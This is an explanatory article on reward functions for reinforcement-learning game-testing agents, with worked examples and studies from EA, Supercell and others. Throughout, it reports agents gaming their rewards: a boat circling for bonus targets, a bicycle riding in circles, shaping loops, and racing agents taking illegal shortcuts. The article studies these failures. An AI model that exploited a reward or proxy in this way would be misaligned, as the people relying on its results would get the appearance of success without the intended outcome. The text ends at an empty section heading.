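# Reward design for game-testing agents: how the reward function can create unwanted incentives

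## What is a game-testing agent, and why does its reward matter?

A game-testing agent is a program that plays a video game to reveal something about it, such as a crash, a spot the player cannot leave, or a strategy that wins too often. Many such agents learn to play by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the numbers is called the reward function. A person has to write this function, and the agent will pursue whatever it rewards, even where that differs from what the testers hoped to learn.

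Game-testing agents take over the work of playtesting. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2019) describes this work from inside the publisher Electronic Arts (EA). Playtesters look for game-breaking bugs and glitches, and check whether the game delivers the experience its designers intended. For example, the designers of *The Sims Mobile*, a game about everyday life with no set way to win, wanted to know whether the different careers open to a character were about equally hard to complete. Designers study the results, change the game and send it back for more testing.

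Large games need an enormous amount of testing. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2023) reports that the shooter *Battlefield V* had 601 features to test, and that testing them all by hand would take around half a million hours, or about 300 years of work for one person. Conference slides by Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2020) give a smaller example, in which one hour of play on every combination of map and mode takes 2,304 person-hours, or 288 people each day. These figures are Electronic Arts' own estimates of the time fully manual testing would take, not hours that anyone worked. Testers do, however, retest features throughout development, including versions that the studio later scraps, according to the company's *SEED Applies Machine Learning Research to the Growing Demands*.

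### Scripted bots and agents that learn

Studios automated part of this work long before they tried reinforcement learning. EA's system, AutoPlayers, runs scripted bots. *AI for Testing*, a 2019 conference talk by Gillberg, described uses ranging from full 64-player soak tests (long runs under load) to narrow scripted cases. A tester gives the bot an objective, such as moving to a point, defending it or attacking an enemy. Coded rules control how the bot fights. To move, it typically gets a path from the game's navigation system and follows the waypoints. These bots are predictable, so a tester can repeat the same check.

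Scripted bots also go only where developers have prepared a route, usually with a navigation mesh, a map of walkable surfaces built in advance. Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) note that players often get stuck in places where nobody expected them to go, which the mesh rarely covers. Scripts also break when a feature changes, and some behaviour is very hard to script at all. Before *Battlefield 2042* went into full production, even expert players struggled to steer its helicopters, and the developers kept changing the flight settings.

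A learning agent starts with no set route. In Bergdahl and colleagues' experiments, it had roughly the controls of a gamepad (forward and back, turn, strafe, jump) and learned by trial and error which inputs led to reward. Because it isn't told how people are supposed to play the game, it may try things no designer thought of, which the researchers consider an advantage for a tester. When the game changes, the studio can retrain the agent instead of rewriting a script.

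Gillberg and colleagues used learned control only for helicopter flight and the zero-gravity sections of *Dead Space*, and kept EA's existing bots, called AutoPlayers, for the rest. Retraining an agent after the game changes can require new settings, observations and rewards. The team also reports that most game developers lack the expertise to write good reward functions for specific testing behaviours.

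### One small level

An invented castle level illustrates the basic terms. The player's character starts in a courtyard. A key lies in a tower, and a locked gate stands between the courtyard and the exit. The intended route takes ten moves, four to reach and pick up the key, then six to unlock the gate and walk out.

The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which here means where the character is, whether it holds the key, and whether the gate is open. An *action* is one of six things the agent can do: move in any of four directions, jump, or press a button that picks up or drops the key. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, often by giving every action a probability. An *episode* is one run through the level, after which the level resets. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that may well be zero.

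These definitions follow Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, in particular the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the episode, and not the next reward alone. Usually later rewards count for less. If γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, the return from the start of the episode is

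G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. Suppose the castle level pays 10 for reaching the exit and nothing for anything else, and γ is 0.9. A ten-move run then has a return of 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9. A run that wanders about and takes twenty moves earns about 1.4. In practice the discount is often gentler. For one large map Bergdahl and colleagues used a factor of 0.98, at which a reward loses half its value after about 34 steps.

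Small choices in the reward matter a lot even here. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot earns +1 for escaping from a maze and zero at all other times, with no discount, and it shows no improvement. One problem is that every escape has a return of exactly 1, however long it takes, so the robot has no incentive to escape quickly. Elsewhere in the chapter, they mention a common alternative, a reward of −1 for every step before the escape.

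### Sparse rewards and shaping terms

The castle's reward is *sparse*, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. It matches the designer's goal, but an untrained agent presses buttons more or less at random. With six possible actions, any particular sequence of ten moves comes up about once in 60 million attempts. The real odds of getting out are better because longer routes also lead to the exit, but a goal in a commercial game may be thousands of actions away. Until the agent reaches the exit by chance, every episode returns zero and the agent has nothing to learn from.

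One way around this is to start from human play. In *CA2*, Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues (2026) trained agents to trigger a chosen function in a game's code. The reward is 0 when the target function runs and −1 at every other step. They trained the agents on recordings of people playing the games as testers would, with 300 runs in one game and 200 in a simpler one, so the agents did not have to search blindly for the function.

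Designers can also add a *shaping term*, an extra reward for progress along the way. Bergdahl and colleagues gave their agents a small reward for each movement towards a goal and an equal penalty for each movement away from it. Even with this extra reward, training took between 50 million and a billion frames of play, depending on the game's complexity.

Sutton and Barto are wary of this practice. They argue that the reward should tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. In their example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. Designers who add a shaping term accept this risk because the agent may learn nothing without one.

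### Winning is not testing

Suppose training goes well and the agent now leaves the castle in ten moves every time. That is success for a player, but the tester has learned only that one route works.

The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a policy that maximises score may repeat a safe route and never try optional mechanics, unusual action sequences or recovery from failure. In EA's experiments, Bergdahl and colleagues' agents spread evenly across the map early in training but kept to a nearly optimal path once fully trained. The agent with the highest return therefore did not cover the most ground, and a studio that keeps only the finished policy loses some of the most useful play. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent that explores may be better than one that finishes quickly when developers want to trace the origin of unintended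 behaviour.

*GBQA* (2026), a benchmark for language models as game testers, formally defines success for a tester. The game contains a set of bugs, and the agent explores the game and submits a set of reports. The agent's objective, which does not include winning the game, is for the reports to cover the bugs, each in enough detail for an engineer to reproduce and fix it.

This definition is good but, for most purposes, unusable as a reward. Testers can compute the share of bugs found when they have planted the bugs themselves and kept a list, but nobody has such a list for a real game under development. A reward function has to reward something that a program can measure during play, such as distance to a goal or new places visited, and the designer has to hope that the agent finds bugs in the process. Such a substitute measure is called a *proxy*.

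Skill at play helps an agent find bugs, because it cannot find a bug in a room it never reaches, but an agent that plays well can still miss bugs. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) tested language models at Riot Games with no further training and no reward function. GPT-6 Astra completed an unpublished role-playing game in both of its attempts, with combat skipped. In separate trials on individual quests, it found 31 of 48 planted bugs, which tied for the best result among the four models compared.

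### What the oracle adds

A tester has to reach the faulty behaviour and recognise that it is faulty. The *test oracle* is the rule or person that decides whether behaviour is faulty. The term comes from general software testing. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) explains that this decision has long been hard to automate there because developers often have no detailed specification of correct behaviour to check against.

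Some kinds of game defect are harder to detect automatically than others. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) lists the categories that earlier work had identified: the game crashes, the agent gets stuck and cannot win, the game is too easy or too hard, the game enters an invalid state, or the graphics or sound go wrong. A program can detect a crash, but judging whether a fight is too hard is more difficult because the answer depends on the intended player. *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022) reviewed the literature and found that few papers presented or even discussed an oracle, the means of deciding whether a test has passed, and that in some it was hard to work out what the authors were trying to test.

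A test with a learning agent involves a question the tester wants answered, a reward that drives the agent, and an oracle that flags defects. These can be quite different. In one of their experiments, Bergdahl and colleagues wanted to find where on a map a player could get trapped. They rewarded agents for approaching navigation goals and included no reward term for traps. As the oracle, they plotted the positions where agents ran out of time and inspected the plot by eye. All five trap areas showed up because agents also wandered into the traps on their way to the goals, which depended on the map and the stage of learning. It is easy to find cases where pursuing the reward would not answer the tester's question. Adaikkappan and colleagues point out that the same game state can trigger different functions depending on the agent's action, so an agent could visit every state and still leave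 much of the code unrun.

### Exploiting the game and exploiting the reward

Specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI laboratory DeepMind. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over. In another, a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus targets instead of finishing the race.

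They also count cases where an agent exploits a bug in its simulator, such as a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. That is a failure for someone who wants a walking robot, but a game tester wants to find such bugs because the simulator is the product being tested. To judge an agent's odd behaviour, we therefore have to know where the defect is.

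The castle can supply a case of each. Suppose a level designer has left a crate beside the gate. The agent jumps onto the crate, clears the gate without the key and reaches the exit in six moves, for a return of 5.9 where the intended route earns 3.9. This is a *game exploit*, an unintended feature that gives the player an advantage. The reward paid for a quick exit and got one. The defect is in the level, and the studio now knows to move the crate. (EA's agents did something similar when they walked through a wall that lacked collision.)

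In a version of the level without the crate, the designer might try to speed up training by adding a shaping term of 2 points for each time the agent picks up the key. The same button picks up and drops the key. Picking it up once and leaving is worth about 5.3, while picking it up and dropping it indefinitely is worth about 7.7, so the best policy under this reward is to stay in the tower and repeat the cycle. The defect is in the shaping term rather than the level, since players may reasonably put a key down.

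The oracle may not distinguish these cases. An oracle that detects stuck agents would flag the juggling run, and the studio might spend a day looking for a fault in a level that works. An oracle that checks only for crashes would record hours of play without a problem, even though the agent never touched the gate. The crate run found a real defect but might raise no flag, because the agent finished the level. Someone would have to notice that it did so without the key.

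## How do designers turn a testing goal into a reward?

The testers of *Battlefield 2042* wanted to know whether a player could fly a helicopter to every place the designers intended without getting stuck. To build a reward that stands in for that question, designers need a task the agent can practise and quantities the game can measure while it does. Gillberg and colleagues describe how they did this for the helicopters and for the zero-gravity sections of *Dead Space*.

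### From a question about helicopters to a formula

The designers settled on the task of flying through a chain of waypoints, which AutoPlayers generates one at a time. In *Battlefield 2042*, the agent starts in a parked helicopter and has to take off, fly between waypoints and land at the last one. In *Dead Space*, it only has to move between random points. Once an agent can do this, testers can send it to a location on the map and see whether it arrives.

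A reward for the final landing alone would be very sparse, so the agent receives a reward at every step:

r = A/d + B·f + C·p + D·h

A, B, C and D are weights, which set how much each part counts. (Gillberg and colleagues write them as Greek letters, including γ, but their γ is not a discount factor.) The other letters are measurements:

- *d* is the agent's distance from the straight line through the previous waypoint and the current one. If **u** runs from the previous waypoint to the agent, and **v** from the previous waypoint to the current one, then d = |**u** × **v**| / |**v**|. The top of the fraction is the area of the parallelogram with sides **u** and **v**, and dividing by the length of **v** leaves its height.
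- *f* measures how well the agent faces the waypoint, ignoring height. It is 1 when the agent points straight at it, 0 when side-on and −1 when it points directly away.
- *p* is progress: the distance to the waypoint one step ago minus the distance now. It is negative when the agent moves away.
- *h* is 1 when the agent is within a set distance of the waypoint, and 0 otherwise.

The *Battlefield 2042* reward adds a penalty when the helicopter tilts 90 degrees or more from upright. Collisions destroy the helicopter, and it is likely to hit the ground if it flies on its side, especially while landing. The *Dead Space* reward needs no such penalty because nothing falls in zero gravity.

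Only the arrival term, D·h, rewards what the testers asked about. The other terms are for shaping and reflect the designers' ideas about how to fly, such as that a straight line is the best route. The line and facing terms also reward a helicopter for just hovering in the right place, so an agent might be able to exploit them.

Dividing by *d* makes the reward rise steeply near the line. Moving from 10 metres away to 5 adds 0.1A, while moving from 1 metre to half a metre adds a full A. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to stay close to the line. That suits a test of whether a location is reachable, but it would work poorly for finding places off the route where a player might get trapped.

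The weights also have to balance quantities on very different scales. Suppose all four weights are 1, and the helicopter is 5 metres from the line, points 60 degrees away from the waypoint and has just come 2 metres closer to it. The line term is 0.2, the facing term 0.5 and the progress term 2, so progress dominates. If the game measures distance in kilometres instead, the same moment gives 200 for the line, 0.5 for facing and 0.002 for progress. The line term now dominates, even though the designers' priorities are the same.

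No term in the formula refers to a defect. If the helicopter never reaches a certain rooftop, someone has to work out whether the game blocks the way or the agent flies badly.

### Why every reward needs a matching observation

An agent chooses its actions from a list of numbers that the game supplies at each step, its *observations*. Gillberg and colleagues advise designers to check that every reward corresponds to something on that list. Theirs does:

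| Reward term | What it rewards or penalises | Matching observation |
|---|---|---|
| A/d | Staying near the line | Distance to the line |
| B·f | Facing the waypoint | Alignment with the waypoint |
| C·p | Getting closer | Distance to the waypoint, velocity |
| D·h | Arriving | Distance to the waypoint |
| Tilt penalty | Flying sideways or upside down | Rotation |

Their example of a mismatch is a helicopter that loses reward when it hits the ground but cannot observe its height. The same observations would sometimes precede a penalty and sometimes not, so the penalty would look random to the agent. They warn that a seemingly random reward can undo the training.

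The castle level has the same problem. If the agent can observe its position but not whether it holds the key, the tower looks identical before and after it picks up the key, so the agent cannot tell when to press the button and when to leave.

Gillberg and colleagues prefer too many observations to too few, but each one takes processor time during training and when the finished agent runs. They ruled out camera images for the helicopters because they were training 250 agents at once, and drawing a separate view for each would have taken too much computing power. Images would also have made the agents sensitive to every new texture the artists added.

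### Rewarding the defect itself

The helicopter reward teaches an agent to get around and leaves the defects to the testers. For some defects a designer can be more direct. A program can measure how long the game takes to draw each frame, so *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* puts slow frames into the reward. The method, RELINE, adds two numbers at each step:

r = game reward + performance reward

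The game reward teaches the agent to play well enough to get anywhere, and the performance reward pays it for finding slow spots.

The researchers first tried this with planted bugs in two simple games. In CartPole, the player slides a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. In MsPacman, the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. The researchers marked two narrow strips in CartPole, one on each side of the centre, and four gates in the maze as bug locations. The program counted a bug as found whenever an agent entered one of these places, although the game did not slow down there.

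The agent earned a reward of 1 for each step it kept the pole balanced, or for each dot it ate. It earned 50 for reaching a bug, but only on the first visit in each episode. This limit fit the bugs' purpose, which was to represent the heavy loading that happens when a player first enters an area. It also stopped the agent from collecting 50 repeatedly by stepping back and forth.

The researchers compared RELINE with an agent that received only the game reward and with one that pressed buttons at random. They trained each learning agent ten times and ran each trained version for 1,000 episodes. The table gives the median number of episodes in which each kind of agent found the bugs.

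| Bugs found in one episode | RELINE | Play-only agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, at least one of two | 984 | 706 | 11 |
| CartPole, both | 47 | 1 | 0 |
| MsPacman, at least one of four | 989 | 680 | 23 |
| MsPacman, all four | 907 | 23 | 1 |

The play-only agent did well at finding one of the two CartPole bugs because a cart that drifts in either direction will probably cross a strip. Finding both was hard even for RELINE. The researchers note that human players also struggle to move the cart to one side and then the other without dropping the pole.

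The size of the rewards may have contributed. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so balancing alone can earn 1,000. An agent that finds one bug and then only balances the pole ends with 1,050, and finding the second bug would raise that to 1,100. If trying for the second bug makes the pole fall halfway through the episode, the agent ends with about 550. On those figures, trying raises the expected reward only if it fails less than one time in eleven.

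Another possible cause is that the CartPole agent cannot observe which bug it has already found. It observes only the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The MsPacman agent sees the screen, where the missing dots are a rough record of where it has been, and RELINE usually found all four bugs in that game. The two games differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

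In both games, the researchers tied the reward to places they had chosen. The results show that an agent will go where it is rewarded for going, but not that it can find a slow spot nobody knew about.

### Real slowdowns in a racing game

For that, the researchers turned to SuperTuxKart, an open-source kart racing game, and measured real drawing times. A penalty for every step before the finish would have been the simplest game reward, but they expected training to take too long. They rewarded progress instead:

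- The *game reward* is −1 if the kart is more than 20 units from the centre of the track. Otherwise it is the distance gained along the track in that step, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 10.
- The *performance reward* is 10 if the kart is within 20 units of the centre and the game takes more than 18.36 milliseconds to draw the next four frames. Otherwise it is 0.

The 20-unit limit keeps the agent close to where real players drive. The play-only agent also received 1,000 for crossing the finish line. RELINE's bonus for finishing was ten times the total performance reward it had earned in that episode, so an agent that found nothing slow got no bonus. Before discounting, a slow step was worth 10 immediately and another 100 if the agent finished, compared with at most 10 for driving forward.

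To decide what counted as slow, the researchers let the play-only agent drive for 300 episodes, took the average drawing time plus five standard deviations, and added a correction for the extra load during training. The resulting threshold corresponds to about 218 frames per second, far smoother than any player needs, because they used powerful hardware and the lowest graphics settings. Even the slowest spot RELINE found ran at about 61 frames per second. The reward therefore identifies spots that are unusually slow for that machine and those settings, and someone would still have to check whether players would notice them.

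In 1,000 episodes after training, RELINE found 173 slow spots and the play-only agent found 33. The random agent found 90, all near the starting line because it could not drive any further. These results are better evidence than the planted-bug results because RELINE had no information about where to look, though they come from one track in one game.

RELINE found slow spots mostly near the start and end of the track. The middle may have fewer of them, but the researchers suspect that the training and the reward also played a part. Unlike the planted bugs, a slow spot earned a reward on every visit, so an agent that had learned a few near the start could keep returning to them. A lap took about 70 seconds and an episode allowed 90, so the agent may also have used the spare time to explore before crossing the finish line. The play-only agent found 19 slow spots that RELINE missed. A studio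 that assumed RELINE had found every slow spot could wrongly conclude that the middle of the track was fine.

### How the weights get chosen

Designers turn a testing goal into a reward mostly by trial and error. The RELINE researchers spent at least a week on each version of the SuperTuxKart reward, including programming, training and analysis. They could not run several versions at once, because other work on the machine would have distorted the frame times.

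*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite and colleagues, 2025) records how an expert adjusted the reward weights for a driving agent over six rounds of training. The agent had to drive laps of a racetrack as fast as possible without leaving the road. Its reward was a weighted sum of four terms covering speed, leaving the road, position across the road and following the track. After each round, the expert saw a summary of the results, with no video, and chose new weights.

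The expert began with a weight of 1 for speed and a penalty weight of 1 for leaving the road. The agent completed no laps and ran out of time in 94% of test episodes. Adding a reward for following the track raised the success rate to 13.6%. The rate rose to 66% with an off-road penalty of 10 and to 93.6% with a penalty of 50. When the expert doubled the penalty to 100, the rate fell to 26%.

More than half of the episodes in that last round ended in timeouts, perhaps because driving slowly had become the safest option. Luck may also have played a part. The success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points across the five training runs, so some of these agents may have driven well. Either way, the expert could not have predicted from the weights that a penalty of 100 for leaving the road would produce agents that left it more often than a penalty of 50 did.

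A reward for the right event can still be too large. Supercell used bots to test its game *mo.co* before launch, and PocketGamer.biz's *How Mo.co used AI to test the player experience* gives killing a boss as an example of a rewarded event. In conference slides, Supercell's data scientist Markus Ojala (Ojala (2025)) explains that when a bot finally kills the boss, the huge reward makes the killing blow much more likely in future. The same update can also make the bot less likely to take the correct path at the start, so that it never reaches the boss on the next run. Supercell used a training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, that limits how much a single update can change the policy.

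Gillberg and colleagues made trial and error easier by testing rewards and observations in a simple prototype built in Unity, a widely used game engine. The set-up needed very little tuning when they moved it to simplified versions of the real games. They also recommend starting from a stable version of the game and accepting updates only once training works. Otherwise, a designer who sees the agent get worse cannot tell whether the new weights or the new build caused it.

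### Who can write these rewards?

Gillberg and colleagues say that most game developers lack the expertise to write good rewards, and these examples help explain why. A level designer who knows what good flying looks like still needs experience with reinforcement learning to know that an unobservable penalty can ruin training, or that a change of units can make three of the four reward terms negligible. They add that the impressive results in the research literature depend partly on the specialists who set up the training, and might be impossible without them. *Enhancing Automated Video Game Regression Testing* (2026) still lists effective reward functions among the main challenges.

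Reward designers can work with someone who knows the desired behaviour well. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional goalkeeper on an agent for EA's football game. The agent plays against customers and does no testing, but its designers also had to turn a goal into a reward. They set up simple training situations, asked the goalkeeper how a real player would act in each, and wrote the reward from the answers. The agent gets reward for making saves and for standing near the line between the ball and the centre of the goal. It is penalised for unnecessary movement, because it never tires and could otherwise exploit that by moving constantly.

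The penalty reflects what studios want from such agents. An earlier study interviewed seventeen people who build game agents at large studios, independent studios and industrial research labs. Sestini and colleagues cite it as evidence that the industry needs human-like behaviour and has little use for agents built to beat the game. Early versions of their own agent beat the existing goalkeeper fairly easily but moved too erratically to be believable or fun to play against. Electronic Arts has since put the method into *EA SPORTS FC 26*, according to the company's *How FC creatives made the most human-like goalkeepers* (2026).

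Another response is to have a language model do the specialist's job. Afonso and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the same summaries as their expert. The model's first weights produced a success rate of 12.4%, which rose to 73.6% after one round of feedback and ended at 80.4%. The expert's best agent did better than the model's final agent, but the expert's final agent did far worse.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write both the reward terms and their weights for a racing agent. The instruction was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Sportsmanship is hard to measure, so the researchers judged the agents by how long they spent touching other cars and driving off the course. They needed the second measure because some agents took illegal shortcuts. When a person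 commented on the best agent after each round, all ten final agents stayed within the limits. When a language model commented instead, only three did. Both experiments used models that are now well out of date, so human feedback may make less difference today.

EA's hockey testers could adjust their agents' reward themselves. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) looked for ways of scoring too easily against the computer-controlled goalie in *NHL 26*. They rewarded the agent for each goal and added shaping terms for moving the puck closer to the net and for taking shots with a good chance of going in. In 20 separate training runs, every agent settled on one of the same two shots. Testers would have had to fix those two before the agents were likely to find anything else.

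The researchers therefore trained a series of agents and withheld the reward for strategies that earlier agents had found. A strategy counts as already found if the agent uses the same type of shot from within 2 metres of the earlier position. A playtester who wants more variety can change 2 metres to 4 without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. Six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had discovered earlier and that were still in the old build used for the experiment. A person still has to review the results, because the agent gets the same reward for an exploit as for a good shot that the designers intended.

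The rule for withholding the reward missed goals that some agents learned to score without shooting. The program initially recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot, so it had no record of these goals to exclude from later rewards.

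## How can a shaping term become the agent's real goal?

Designers add a shaping term to guide an agent towards the task reward, but the agent receives only the total and can't tell which part came from the task. If the shaping term can yield more reward than the task, the agent's best policy is to collect the shaping reward and leave the task undone.

Designers themselves often fail to distinguish shaping terms from the task reward. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* reports a review of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, 13 of which used shaping. The reviewers worked out the full reward for eight of those 13, and none of the eight explained which terms were shaping and which defined the task.

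### Ten metres to the goal

Suppose an agent stands 10 metres from a goal and moves 1 metre per step, either towards it or away. The agent receives a reward of 20 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. It also receives 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away. The discount factor is 0.99.

An agent that walks straight to the goal collects ten payments of 1, and the 20 arrives with the last of them:

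(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹) + 20 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 9.56 + 18.27 ≈ 27.8

An agent that steps forward and back for ever is paid on every second step:

1 + 0 + 0.99² + 0 + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

The loop earns nearly twice as much reward as reaching the goal. The agent can do slightly better by walking to within a metre of the goal and looping there, for a return of about 54.1. It is also likely to discover the loop first, because random steps earn the shaping reward about half the time, while reaching the goal by chance takes a long series of lucky steps.

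In this example, the reward for reaching the goal would have to be about 49 before finishing became the best plan. Lowering the discount factor below about 0.976 would also make finishing the best plan, but it would reduce the value of distant goals. At a factor of 0.95, a reward of 20 that is a hundred steps away is worth only about 0.12 at the start.

The simplest repair is to charge 1 for each metre of retreat. The loop then returns

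1 − 0.99 + 0.99² − … = 1 / (1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.5

and walking straight still returns 27.8. Bergdahl and colleagues' agents had an equal penalty of this kind, and the progress term in the helicopter reward works the same way. (It is close to a general form called potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged under stated conditions.)

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, analyse a similar loop for agents that learn by imitating an expert. In their simplified case, the agent earns R whenever it does what the expert would do, and 0 otherwise. Finishing carries no extra prize. One step from the end, finishing is worth R, while alternating between a wrong action and a right one is worth

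γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²)

The loop gives the higher return whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.618, and in practice γ is nearly always higher. If a wrong action is penalized by R instead of going unpenalized, the loop gives the lower return at every discount factor.

### Bonuses that the agent can collect again

In a classic case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. They explain, in a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), that their first experiments rewarded riding towards the goal and did not punish riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. A bicycle can't step backwards, so the loop here is a circle. Half of each lap approaches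 the goal and earns reward, and the other half goes unpunished.

Klassen's slides illustrate this with a small chain of positions. Each step gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A forward step now gives 2 and a backward step gives -1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. With no discount, repeating this enough times will earn more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

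Later accounts have changed the story slightly. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the agent riding in small circles and earning reward for moving near the goal. In the original passage, the agent did not have to get near the goal at all, which is more worrying for a designer.

The same paper describes a football-playing robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate, a case it credits to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents it only as something that might happen, with the agent repeatedly touching and "untouching" the ball. The robot is weaker evidence than the bicycle, which was at least described by the people who ran the experiment. Many such stories have circulated mainly as anecdotes, so for *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts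 of surprising behaviour and checked their accuracy. Sixteen are new accounts from the scientists themselves.

The boat race is much better documented. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent on CoastRunners, a game in which most people would try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

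The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after being hit. It drove in a large circle and timed its turns to knock each target over just as it came back. While doing this, it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Its score was on average 20% higher than human players' scores, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally, so it would have looked like an excellent racer on a table of scores alone.

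Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. The game's own designers supplied this reward, and it probably works for people because they already intend to finish the boat race. Clark and Amodei suggest that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's runs might have stopped the circling.

### Payments that make finishing costly

Finishing a level can also reduce an agent's total reward, even if no single bonus looks suspicious. In the castle level, with a reward of −1 per step and no discount, the ten-move route returns −10 and any slower route returns less. If a designer adds 2 to the reward for every step to avoid negative numbers, the ten-move route returns 10, but wandering until a 200-step time limit returns 200.

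Knox explains that adding the same constant to every reward is harmless only if all possible runs from a given state have the same length. A level with an exit or any way to die breaks that condition.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, isolates the effect in a world with three states. The agent can move between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. It should stay if each step earns +1 and leave if each step earns −1. Both versions are needed because an algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending episodes will do very well on the −1 version and badly on the +1 version, so someone who ran only the −1 version would think the algorithm worked.

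Jena and colleagues saw both biases when they trained agents in small grid levels, one of which required picking up a key to open a locked door. Agents whose rewards were always positive tended not to complete the task. When rewards were always negative, agents in the simpler levels learned to reach the goal because that was the only way to stop losing points. They did so even when every step carried the same penalty, so the reward contained no information about the expert. A good success rate can therefore come from a reward that contains no information about how to do the task.

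### Penalties that reward giving up

Negative rewards worked in those levels because reaching the goal was the only way to end the level. Other levels in the study also ended when the agent touched lava or opened the wrong door, and agents with negative rewards settled on poorer policies in those levels.

For example, suppose the castle gives −1 per step and has a pit two moves from the start, and falling in ends the episode. Reaching the exit gives a return of −10 and falling into the pit gives −2, so the best policy is to jump into the pit. A penalty of 20 for falling lowers the pit's return to −22, which fixes the problem for an agent that knows the way out. But an untrained agent that needs 200 steps to find the exit would still get a higher return by falling in.

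Heavy penalties can also produce agents that do nothing. Knox gives an example in which a car earns 10 for reaching its destination, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, which is better than the score for staying parked, though most people would rather the car stayed parked. If the designer raises the penalty to 100, the same policy averages −1, so staying parked scores higher. But staying parked now also scores higher than any policy that crashes on more than one trip in eleven. An agent that is still learning crashes far more often than that, so it may stop driving before it learns to drive safely.

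A penalty for inactivity can also be too small. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects solutions from a competition to make a simulated skeleton walk at a requested velocity. The original penalty for not moving was so low that agents stood still. One team multiplied the penalty by 8 and capped it at 12, which made the reward for standing still slightly negative, while moving at the correct velocity still earned 10. The team then added penalties for straight knees, crossed legs and other habits that made the skeleton trip. It used only penalties because, when it tried adding positive rewards, the agent optimised for what the team called "fake rewards".

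### When one term outweighs the rest

Sometimes every term rewards something reasonable, but their relative sizes cause problems. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested this with a simulated walker that received a survival bonus for each step it stayed upright. The researchers tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then compared the trained walkers on the reward excluding the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. Without a bonus, the agent struggled to discover a basic walking gait. When the bonus was too large, the agent collected it and neglected the other terms.

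In reward functions for driving, the rewards for progress can outweigh the penalty for a crash. In Knox's illustration, a car gets 1 for each of four steps of progress and then loses 1 by crashing, for a total of 3, while a car that stays parked gets 0. The reviewers used nine published reward functions to compare a drive that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never moves, and seven gave the crash the higher return. The trained cars did not necessarily crash, since a completed drive might score higher still.

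*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) shows one way to keep shaping rewards small. The researchers bred a team of simulated football players by genetic programming, which keeps the better programs in a population and recombines or alters them to make new ones. Rewarding only goals would have given the early teams almost nothing to improve on, so the researchers also gave credit for getting near the ball and for kicking it.

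In the scoring system for one team at the 1998 RoboCup simulation contest, each kind of success counted for more than all the lesser ones combined. Nearness to the ball affected the score by thousandths, kicking by hundredths and goals by whole points, and winning the match counted most. A player could improve its nearness score only by getting closer to the ball than it had started, and the kicking score had a fixed range, so a player could not earn as much by staying near the ball and kicking it as by scoring a goal. The team finished mid-table with one win, one draw and one loss. Even with this scaling, the lesser terms still determine which behavior is rewarded until a team learns to score.

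### An audit of the helicopter reward

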